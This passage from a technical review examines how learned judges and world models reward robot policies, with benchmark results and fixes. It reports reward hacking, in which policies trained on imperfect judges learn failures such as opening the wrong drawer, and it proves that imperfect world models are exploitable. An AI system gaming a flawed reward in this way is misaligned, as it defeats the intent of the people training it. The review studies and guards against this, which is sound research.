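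Even 10% is twice the original success rate. If the policy learned to reproduce the approved attempts exactly, each round of training would multiply the odds of success by TPR/FPR. With the judge in the first row, the success rate would go from 5% to 19%, then 52%, then 83%. With CureWM's rates, it would take four rounds to reach 48%. But this calculation holds only if the judge is equally likely to approve every kind of failure.

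### Failures that look like successes

Suppose a second kettle stands beside the one the robot should lift. At first the robot lifts the right kettle in 5% of attempts, the wrong one in 5%, and nothing in 90%. The judge approves 90% of lifts of either kettle and 2% of the attempts that lift nothing. Its overall FPR is 6.6%, much lower than the 20% above.

After one round of imitating the approved attempts, the robot lifts the right kettle 42% of the time and the wrong one equally often. After two rounds, each figure is close to 50%. The success rate has risen tenfold, so the training appears to have worked. The judge has not changed, but its false positive rate on this policy's attempts is now nearly 90%, because almost all the remaining failures are lifts of the wrong kettle, which it approves.

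In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in a simulator. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. The researchers trained copies of one policy on different rewards, including Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. Before training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

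| Source of the reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Policies trained in the simulator behaved similarly on a real robot arm. Those trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record and 8.3% for the original policy.

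Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check. On the original policy's attempts, its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.85. But for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures, it was only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(success vs wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(success vs other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, about 17%. In most of the other failures the robot achieved very little, so they were easy to recognise, and they made up most of the average.

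To explain which outcomes grow, Luo and colleagues consider training that maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point π₀. The best policy then produces an attempt τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

where *r* is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes were well above 0.32, so both grew. It didn't help that Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

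Developers can make this comparison before any training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes, and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. This took Luo and colleagues 120 to 512 attempts, while each training run took 5,040. On a second task, stacking a cube next to a decoy, they predicted that Robometer would cause trouble in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Their predictions were right in all nine of their studies, though they made two of the predictions after training. The check can only cover failures that the starting policy already produces, so it can miss new behaviour that training creates.

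The same paper also describes a fix for policies trained in simulation. After each attempt, software puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, renders the images again, and has Robometer score the new images. This lowered the average score for opening the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points during training. The fix would not help with a peg that stops just short of its hole, because the robot has moved the right object.

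### How accurate current judges are

Lee and Wagenmaker built RoboReward mainly from successful attempts in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and created failures from them. They paired some videos with a new instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf, and cut others short while keeping the original instruction. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to describe the videos, plan the new instructions and check the results. They also added real attempts by robot policies from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots on tasks they choose themselves.

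Every example has a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). The training set has 45,072 examples and the test set has 2,831. A person checked each test example and discarded those with a wrong score. The researchers compared 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one.

| Model | Error on all test data | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
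| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B started | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The overall ranking may favour GPT-5 mini and the models trained on its labels, because the people checking the test set could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning. On the RoboArena part of the test, where the scores originally came from people, RoboReward 8B still did best, but its advantage over the model it started from shrank from 0.227 to 0.079.

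An average error also doesn't reveal the false positive rate. A judge that is one point off on two-thirds of attempts has an average error of 0.67, and so does a judge that is right five times out of six but otherwise gives a 5 to an attempt that achieved nothing. A policy could learn to exploit the second judge much more easily. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an embodied-reasoning model, made this kind of mistake when it gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was meant to open a drawer but left it closed. Asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. It made the opposite mistake too, giving a 2 to a robot that had opened the drawer.

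FailBench tests yes-or-no verdicts instead, on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes approved and the share of failures rejected. The slope in the reward formula follows directly from it:

TPR − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which gives a slope of 0.54. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, for a slope of 0.24. It may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained to give grades rather than judge success or failure, but all five judges built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were based on.

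The type of task made a large difference. On assembly tasks, where success depends on small parts making contact, no judge scored above 0.60, and RoboReward 8B scored 0.50, which means its reward carried no information about success on these tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of the better judges and found that it tended to count ambiguous evidence as success. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, so a small part of the problem was that the important details took up too little of the picture.

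A judge can do much better on a robot it was trained on. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 recordings to estimate the probability of success from ten frames, plus the final view from any other cameras. The table compares it with the same model before this training, given the same images.

| Test attempts | RoboJev: balanced accuracy / AUROC | Starting model: balanced accuracy / AUROC |
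|---|---|---|
| 268 on a familiar type of robot | 95.2% / 0.993 | 88.1% / 0.979 |
| 459 from unfamiliar labs and robots | 78.2% / 0.890 | 79.4% / 0.900 |

The extra training helped on the familiar robot but not elsewhere. If 5% of attempts succeed and RoboJev misjudges successes and failures at the same rate, about half of its approvals would be correct on the familiar robot and 16% on the unfamiliar ones. Its probabilities also became less reliable, with the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate growing from 3 to 15 percentage points.

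Chen also tested RoboJev on videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and it judged 126 of 135 correctly. But the original sample had 200 videos, and Chen left out 65 because the person labelling them couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. If RoboJev's judgments were used as rewards, it would have to score those attempts too. Chen did not train a policy with RoboJev.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges, including several recent general models, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The attempt at a task that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest was the most complete one at least three-quarters of the time, whereas a random choice would be right less than half the time. GPT-6.1 Sol also rarely gave high scores to attempts in which the robot made the right motions without the right effect, or used the wrong object or destination. Some specialised judges scored at least half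 of these failures as highly as a typical success. No judge had a way to report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best final scores are good enough for choosing between attempts and filtering data, but not yet for training a policy directly.

None of these benchmarks includes Gemini Robotics ER 2, so they do not independently check the success-detection results Google DeepMind has published for it.

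A judge's verdict can also change when the instruction is reworded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,390 real robot recordings under 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. Many vision-language models gave the same recording very different rewards, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably fixed this. Such a judge could reward a robot for "lift the kettle" and penalise the same motion for "pick up the kettle", which would teach the robot a difference that doesn't exist. Models trained specifically as reward models were much more stable, but that doesn't guarantee they were accurate, since a judge that approved everything would also be perfectly stable.

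### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

Lee and Wagenmaker trained policies in simulation on three tasks, using reward models of varying accuracy. More accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward, and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

| Source of the reward | Moving the toy monkey | Opening the drawer |
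|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

This is good evidence that a learned judge with many errors can still teach a robot something useful. It is weaker evidence about how much accuracy matters, because it compares only two models. With 20 trials each, chance could explain the difference between RoboReward and the human rewards. RoboReward 8B also increased wrong-drawer failures in Luo and colleagues' simulation, and the real-robot results would not show a similar problem because they count only successes.

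A reward that separates successes from failures well may still be a poor one to train on. In *WAM-RL*, Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a world-action model, which generates a video of what should happen and then acts to match it. They rewarded the model according to how similar the generated video was to the real one. They tried four measures of similarity on a simulated plant-watering task where the original model succeeded 19% of the time. Comparing the motion in the two videos separated successes from failures best, but left the success rate at 19%. Comparing pixels separated them less well, but raised the success rate to 21%. The other two measures, which used learned image features, lowered it to 16% and 17%.

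These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. But a judge that separates successes from failures well could plausibly still provide poor rewards for training. Separation measures how far apart finished successes and failures score, while learning depends on whether a slightly better attempt earns a slightly higher reward. If a policy almost always fails, a judge that recognises only complete success gives it little to learn from.

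Qian and colleagues raised success on LIBERO-Object from 68% to 82% when they based the reward on pixel comparison and also trained the video model on successful attempts. Success reached 78% when they trained only the part that produces actions. Their reward offers some protection against a video model that wrongly predicts success, because the robot has to carry out the action. If the predicted video shows the full kettle rising under a 15 N grip but the real kettle stays on the counter, the videos differ and the reward falls.

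### Rewards for imagined attempts

That protection disappears when a policy trains entirely inside a world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical account of what can then go wrong. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in reality, and J_M(π) the total it can expect in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

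J(π) > J(π′) and J_M(π′) > J_M(π)

so that reality and the model disagree about which is better.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for lifting the full kettle and loses 0.01 point for each newton of grip force. In reality, a 25 N grip lifts the kettle and scores 0.75, while a 15 N grip fails and scores −0.15. In a world model where both grips lift the kettle, the 15 N grip scores 0.85, so training there would teach the robot to use the weaker grip.

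The main theorem is that the set of policies always contains such a pair unless the policies rank in the same order in the model as in reality, or all get the same reward in one of the two. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change increases the reward in reality but lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change form such a pair. If no such change exists, the two rankings must be identical.

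The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a correct reward function, and a set of policies that includes all small variations on at least one of them. Real robots move through continuous states, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. It also doesn't imply that the disagreement is large or that training will find it. But limiting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

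A second result limits how large the disagreement can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, over all states and actions. If γ is the discount on future rewards, 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Reality and the model can't both disagree by more than ε about any pair of policies as long as

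1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

If δ is 0.001, the limit is about 0.1 points out of a possible 10 when ten steps matter, and about 10 points out of a possible 100 when a hundred steps matter. But δ is the model's largest error anywhere, so a model that always shows the full kettle rising under a 15 N grip has a δ of 1, however accurate it is otherwise. The guarantee is then useless for all but the shortest tasks.

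An optimistic world model also makes a good judge less useful. If the model turns a share *b* of failures into apparent successes, the judge's effective false positive rate is

b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

When the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% watches real attempts by a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, 70% of its approvals are correct. If it watches a world model's predictions instead, and the model shows 9% of failed attempts as successes (*b* = 9%), 32% of its approvals are correct. The baseline world model in DreamTrue's simulator tests has roughly this *b*. If *b* is 50%, slightly lower than for the least optimistic command-driven model in MiraBench, 9% of the judge's approvals are correct.

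Developers can avoid this by using the world model to interpret real outcomes instead of generating its own. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the critic, the part of a training system that estimates how much reward is still to come, to also predict the next observation from several recent frames. On simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, scenes and conditions, this raised the average success of one VLA, π0.5, from 49.3% with a standard critic to 64.4%. Another, OpenVLA-OFT, improved only from 77.1% to 77.9%. The simulator supplied the true outcome of every attempt, so these experiments show that learning to predict can help a policy use correct rewards, but they don't test whether a learned judge could replace those rewards.

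*World-Gymnast* (2026) describes the riskier arrangement, in which a video world model generates each attempt, up to 40 steps long, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether it succeeded. GPT-4o's accuracy depends on the videos. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the developers of the same world model measured GPT-4o's balanced accuracy at 0.89 on recordings of one type of robot. On FailBench's wider selection, it was 0.69. These accuracies correspond to slopes of 0.78 and 0.38. Both accuracies were measured mostly or entirely on videos of attempts carried out by a robot or a physics simulator, not on videos generated by a world model.

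## Where in the system the feasibility check should sit

Besides having a judge watch finished attempts, developers can check feasibility alongside the language model that chooses the robot's next step, in the policy's training, in the control loop, or in a physics calculation that runs before the robot moves. Each option needs different information and catches different failures.

| Where the check sits | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
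|---|---|---|---|
| A learned estimate beside the language model | Labelled outcomes for each skill | Skills that the robot can't perform in the current scene | Different ways of performing the same skill |
| A penalty in the policy's training | The shapes and positions of the robot and obstacles | Movements that would hit something | Weak grips, heavy objects, slippery surfaces |
| A consistency check during execution | Recordings of robot actions and what followed | Actions that don't match their predicted results | Failures that the model predicts confidently, or wrongly predicts as successes |
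| A predictor's surprise at a video | A large amount of video | Motion unlike anything in ordinary video | Whether the robot's action would produce that motion |
| A physics calculation | Geometry, mass, friction and suitable equations | Failures that follow from those quantities | Anything the equations leave out |

### Multiplying two scores

SayCan, from 2022, multiplies a language model's score for each skill by a separate value function's estimate of whether the skill will succeed. The robot performs the skill with the highest product. That product is proportional to the probability of making progress, assuming that a skill that fails never helps and that one that succeeds helps with the probability the language model assigns to it.

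Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so the products are 0.06 and 0.27, and the robot looks for a sponge. Once it finds one, the value of picking it up might rise to 0.8. That raises the product to 0.48, so the robot picks up the sponge.

Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged that it chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time, compared with 67% when it used the language model's score alone. The largest difference was on 11 instructions that depended on the current state, such as putting a can on the counter when the task might already be partly done. The full system planned 7 of these correctly, and the language model alone planned 2. On 15 instructions that spelled out the task, both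 scored 93%. The value function therefore helped most by providing information about what was already in view or in the gripper, which is a coarse kind of feasibility.

The estimate also needed a lot of manual adjustment. The value function for picking things up came from reinforcement learning in a simulator, but the robot's movements came from a different policy, which was trained by imitation and succeeded more often. So the value function estimated the success of a policy that the robot didn't use. Its raw values weren't probabilities, so the researchers set values of 0.2 or less to 0 and values of 0.5 or more to 1, and rescaled the rest so that 0.35, for example, became 0.5. They gave putting an object down a fixed probability of 1, because the language model's plans already had the robot pick the object up first.

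A reward would need more detail than SayCan used. The underlying network scored individual movements, but SayCan kept only the highest score for each skill, so "lift the kettle" had one value however the robot gripped it. Developers could use the scores for individual movements instead. The network was also trained on many failed attempts, which this kind of estimate needs. But the movements specified only whether the gripper opened or closed, not how hard it pressed, and the network had no force readings, so it would have given a 15 N grip the same score on either kettle.

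### Penalising near-collisions during training

Imitation training penalises a policy for departing from the demonstrated movement. An error of a given size costs the same whether it takes the arm away from an obstacle or into it. Wei, Wu and Haghbayan (2026), in *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?*, add a term that distinguishes the two:

L = L_imitation + λ × average of (δ − d)², over all cases where d < δ

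Here *d* is the distance between a part of the arm and the obstacle, δ is a safety margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a margin of 10 cm, a part that comes within 4 cm of the obstacle contributes 0.06² = 0.0036. A part that would end up 2 cm inside the obstacle contributes 0.0144, four times as much. A part more than 10 cm away contributes nothing.

Software computes *d* from the arm's dimensions, a box around the obstacle and the joint angles that the policy proposes. These inputs are needed only during training, and afterwards the policy uses just camera images and the instruction. Because the calculation applies to any movement the policy proposes, it can correct movements that no demonstrator made.

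The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter VLA to move a simulated arm to a cube while avoiding a second cube near its path. They then moved the obstacle to a very different place that was still in the way. An attempt counted as a safe success if the arm stayed more than 2 cm from the obstacle and the hand finished within 10 cm of the target.

| Training demonstrations | Safe successes, imitation only | Safe successes, with the penalty |
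|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.3% | 29.0% |
| 80 | 13.5% | 23.3% |
| 120 | 19.0% | 23.0% |

With 40 demonstrations, the penalty reduced near-collisions from 46% of attempts to 30%. It also raised the share of attempts that finished near the target from 15% to 38%, so the policy wasn't just staying far from everything. With 120 demonstrations, the difference shrank to 4 percentage points, less than the margin of error of 7 or 8 points on each figure.

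A stronger penalty can also interfere with the task. With λ at four times its default value, widening the margin from 10 to 15 cm reduced safe successes from 30% to 18%, because the arm more often stopped short of the target.

This method suits constraints that software can calculate from shapes and positions. Distance does not determine whether a 15 N grip will hold the full kettle. Someone also has to specify which objects the robot should avoid, since it has to touch the kettle to lift it. The trained policy still returns movements without a score, but the penalty could form part of a reward wherever the geometry is known. Wei and colleagues tested only one kind of task, in simulation.

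### Checking actions while the robot works

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysReflect-VLA*, place the check between the policy and the motors. The policy proposes several short action sequences. For each one, a network F predicts the state that each action *a* would lead to from the current state *s*. A second network, G, receives the two states and tries to work out which action connected them. The system adds up the differences between the proposed actions and the reconstructed ones:

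E = Σ ‖a − G(s, F(s, a))‖²

If every E is too high, the policy generates new sequences. Otherwise, the robot performs the sequence with the lowest E and then compares the predicted state with the real one. If they differ too much, another model adds a correction to the instruction, such as to use less force or approach from another direction.

The researchers ran each version 100 times on each of five real-robot tasks. Average success rose from 74.2% to 79.6% with the OpenVLA model, and from 82.0% to 85.0% with an improved version. Chance could explain the second gain. With OpenVLA, success rose by 8 percentage points on fitting parts together and 6 on inserting an object into a shelf, two tasks that depend on precise contact.

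Success fell to 70.2% when the researchers kept the check but no longer trained F and G to agree. That is below the 74.2% that OpenVLA achieved without a check, although chance could account for the difference. Either way, the poorly trained check gave no measured benefit.

E measures whether an action fits its predicted result, not whether the action achieves the goal. Suppose F wrongly predicts that a 15 N grip will lift the full kettle. G infers a grip and a lift from the predicted rise, so E is low. If F correctly predicts a slip and G infers a weak grip, E is also low. The formula contains no goal, so E can't serve as a reward by itself.

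The comparison after each action does use a measured outcome. If F predicted a lift and the kettle stayed on the counter, the system would detect the error and could try again with a firmer grip. Retrying works for a kettle that slips a few centimetres but comes too late for a dropped glass. The method also needs real data. Yang and colleagues trained F and G on recordings from real robots and collected failures to train the model that writes the corrections.

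### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

A check that relies on predicted futures also depends on whether the world model predicts pixels or compressed encodings. Supporters of latent prediction expect a model that forecasts encodings to retain more of what matters for control than one that has to reproduce every pixel. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, tested this by training a small network to recover a robot's movement commands from different models' encodings of video. They scored the recovery with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average command. They then trained each model further to infer the robot's action from consecutive frames and repeated the test.

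| Model | What it originally learned to predict | R² before further training | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Hidden parts of videos, as encodings | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Hidden parts of videos, as pixels | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Hidden parts of still images, as encodings | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos-1 tokenizer | The same image, after compression | −0.36 | −0.29 |

The models that reproduced images most faithfully were among the worst at preserving the action, so picture quality is a poor guide to a world model's usefulness for control. Learning from video seems to have mattered more than whether a model predicts pixels or encodings, although the models also differ in other ways. VideoMAE came close to V-JEPA 2 even though it predicts pixels, while Web-DINO, which predicts encodings, did badly. V-JEPA 2 had a clear advantage with noisy images, where it scored 0.66 after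 further training and VideoMAE scored 0.11.

To find out why the further training helped, the researchers repeated it with the actions shuffled so that they no longer matched the videos. Across 26 tasks, training with the correct actions beat training with shuffled ones by 0.84 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.58 for VideoMAE. The models therefore needed to learn which action went with which change, and more robot video alone would not have been enough.

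The scores in the table cover only four of the 26 tasks. Across all 26, V-JEPA 2 scored about zero before further training. Better encodings also didn't clearly improve robot performance. When Yeom and colleagues used several encodings as extra training targets for the VLA π0.5, it succeeded in 65 to 69% of attempts on a set of altered tasks, compared with 68.7% without them.

Recovering an action from its result is also easier than predicting the result from the action. A model can infer from video that a gripper closed and the arm moved up, even if it couldn't have predicted whether the arm would lift the kettle.

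*Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction more directly, using the version of V-JEPA 2 that accepts robot commands. The model planned how an arm should push a freestanding wall, and a physics simulator then carried out the plan. The movements looked sensible but didn't reliably have the intended effect. When the researchers made the wall concrete, the planner didn't adapt. It had only images to work from, so it faced the same problem as a model comparing the two kettles. The researchers report these results as example runs, without success rates.

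### Rewarding videos that look physical

V-JEPA 2 learned to predict the hidden parts of videos, so its errors can measure how surprising a video is. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these errors to compute a reward called WMReward. V-JEPA 2 receives a few frames of a generated video and predicts an encoding of the frames that follow. The reward is high when this prediction is close to the encoding of the frames the generator produced. The method can generate 16 videos and keep the one with the highest reward, and it can also use the reward to steer each video during generation.

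The PhysicsIQ benchmark gives a model three seconds of a real recording and compares its five-second continuation with what really happened. The score depends mainly on where and when things move. WMReward raised the score of the video generator MAGI-1 from 55.2% to 62.0%, and Yuan and colleagues won a 2025 challenge on the benchmark with 62.64%. Using either of two small Qwen VLMs to choose among the 16 videos instead lowered the score slightly. A predictor trained on video was therefore better than these VLMs at recognising realistic motion, even though it had not been trained to judge videos.

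However, WMReward measures how physically realistic a video looks, while a robot's reward has to measure whether an action would work. The score ignores the robot's commands and goal, so a realistic video of the full kettle rising may score high even when the grip should fail. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA 2 has a limited ability to model weight and friction. A robot that did nothing might also get a high reward, since a still scene is easy to predict.

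A related problem arose when MAGI-1 generated videos from text. On another benchmark, the share of its videos that passed the test for physical consistency rose from 25% to 33%, but the share that followed the text fell from 54% to 45%. The reward was calculated without the text, so it couldn't reflect how well a video matched it.

WMReward could still be useful as a filter. Before a judge looks for success in a world model's video, the filter could remove videos in which objects jump or disappear. Scoring a finished video takes much less computation than using the reward to generate one. MAGI-1 needs about 79 times as much computation to generate a video with 16 candidates and steering as it does to generate a single video the ordinary way.

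### Assembling a physics model for each question

An explicit calculation can avoid some of these problems, because equations represent mass and force as separate quantities even when an image shows no sign of them. Thorpe and colleagues argue that a robot should build a small physical model for each question about an action. The robot would choose the variables that affect the answer, estimate their values, apply suitable equations or a simulator, and return the kind of answer the question requires. For the kettle, the grip formula is enough, so the robot doesn't need to simulate the steam or render the kitchen.

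Learned models would still have a role in this design. A vision model could find the kettle, and a language model could suggest which variables matter. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, pictures of a ball about to roll into various objects. Given enough context, it usually named relevant effects, such as momentum and sloshing water, but it often said only that a cup might tip over in cases where the simulated cup did tip. A simulator could settle such borderline cases. But "might" can be the right answer when the question doesn't give the friction or exact weights.

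The harder part is finding values for the variables. In one demonstration, a simulated robot has to pour half a glass of a liquid of unknown viscosity. It first makes a test pour. Software then simulates the same movement with many different viscosities and compares each result with the test pour, looking at how fast the second glass fills, how much liquid stays behind and how much spills. It uses the best match to plan the final pour, so the robot tilts the glass for longer if the liquid is as thick as honey. The unknown liquid was also simulated, so the software already had the right equations and only had to find the viscosity. A real liquid might behave in ways that no viscosity setting reproduces.

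Small errors in the estimates can change the answer. A gripper that applies up to 25 N per finger can lift the full kettle if the friction coefficient is 0.4. If the true coefficient is 0.35, the lift needs 25.2 N per finger and fails. With a margin this small, the model should report that the lift is uncertain or have the robot test the grip first. But the obvious test for a kettle is a short lift, which is nearly the whole task.

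Images don't always supply the values a simulation needs. In another demonstration, the researchers reconstructed a flooded road from aerial images, added simulated water and concluded that a truck could not cross safely. They note that the images didn't establish the road's friction, the depth and speed of the water, or how the truck's mass was distributed. Their conclusion therefore depends on the values they assumed.

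The model must also include the right things. A calculation with the correct mass and friction will show that a kettle can be lifted while its cable is still plugged into the wall, unless something has added the cable to the model. Thorpe and colleagues call the component that chooses what to include an orchestrator, and they say that building one that works on its own is the central open problem.

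### Where measured outcomes can come from

SayCan's value function needs attempts labelled as successes or failures, and the consistency check needs recordings of real actions and their results. V-JEPA 2 can learn from video without either, but it would need recorded commands and outcomes before developers could use its surprise to judge an action. The collision penalty and the grip formula don't need labelled attempts for training, but developers still have to compare them with real attempts to check whether the measurements are accurate and the equations include everything important.

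A simulator can provide these outcomes when people can define success by the positions and contacts of objects. It can check directly whether a drawer is open, one cube rests on another or a peg is fully inserted, and it can run a failing action from the same starting state as a working one. It is most useful for rigid objects whose shape, mass and friction are known. Thorpe and colleagues also simulate soft walls and liquids, but those materials require further values such as stiffness and viscosity. The researchers caution that even their reference simulations may differ from reality. A simulator helps less with goals that people judge by eye, such as a neatly folded towel or a clean counter, because someone must first decide how to measure them.

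When a real robot performs a task, a sensor can record the outcome if the task changes something the sensor measures. A scale under a glass shows how much liquid the robot has poured, and a position sensor on a drawer shows how far it has opened. Many such sensors suit a laboratory or factory, where the same task repeats, better than a home, where the robot meets new objects every day. A force sensor in the robot's wrist travels with it and covers more tasks, including lifting the kettle.

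A force reading alone can't show that the robot has lifted the right kettle if another one weighs the same. A vision model could check the object's identity while the force sensor checks the lift. Splitting the checks this way would help most on tasks such as assembly, where the judges in FailBench did poorly.
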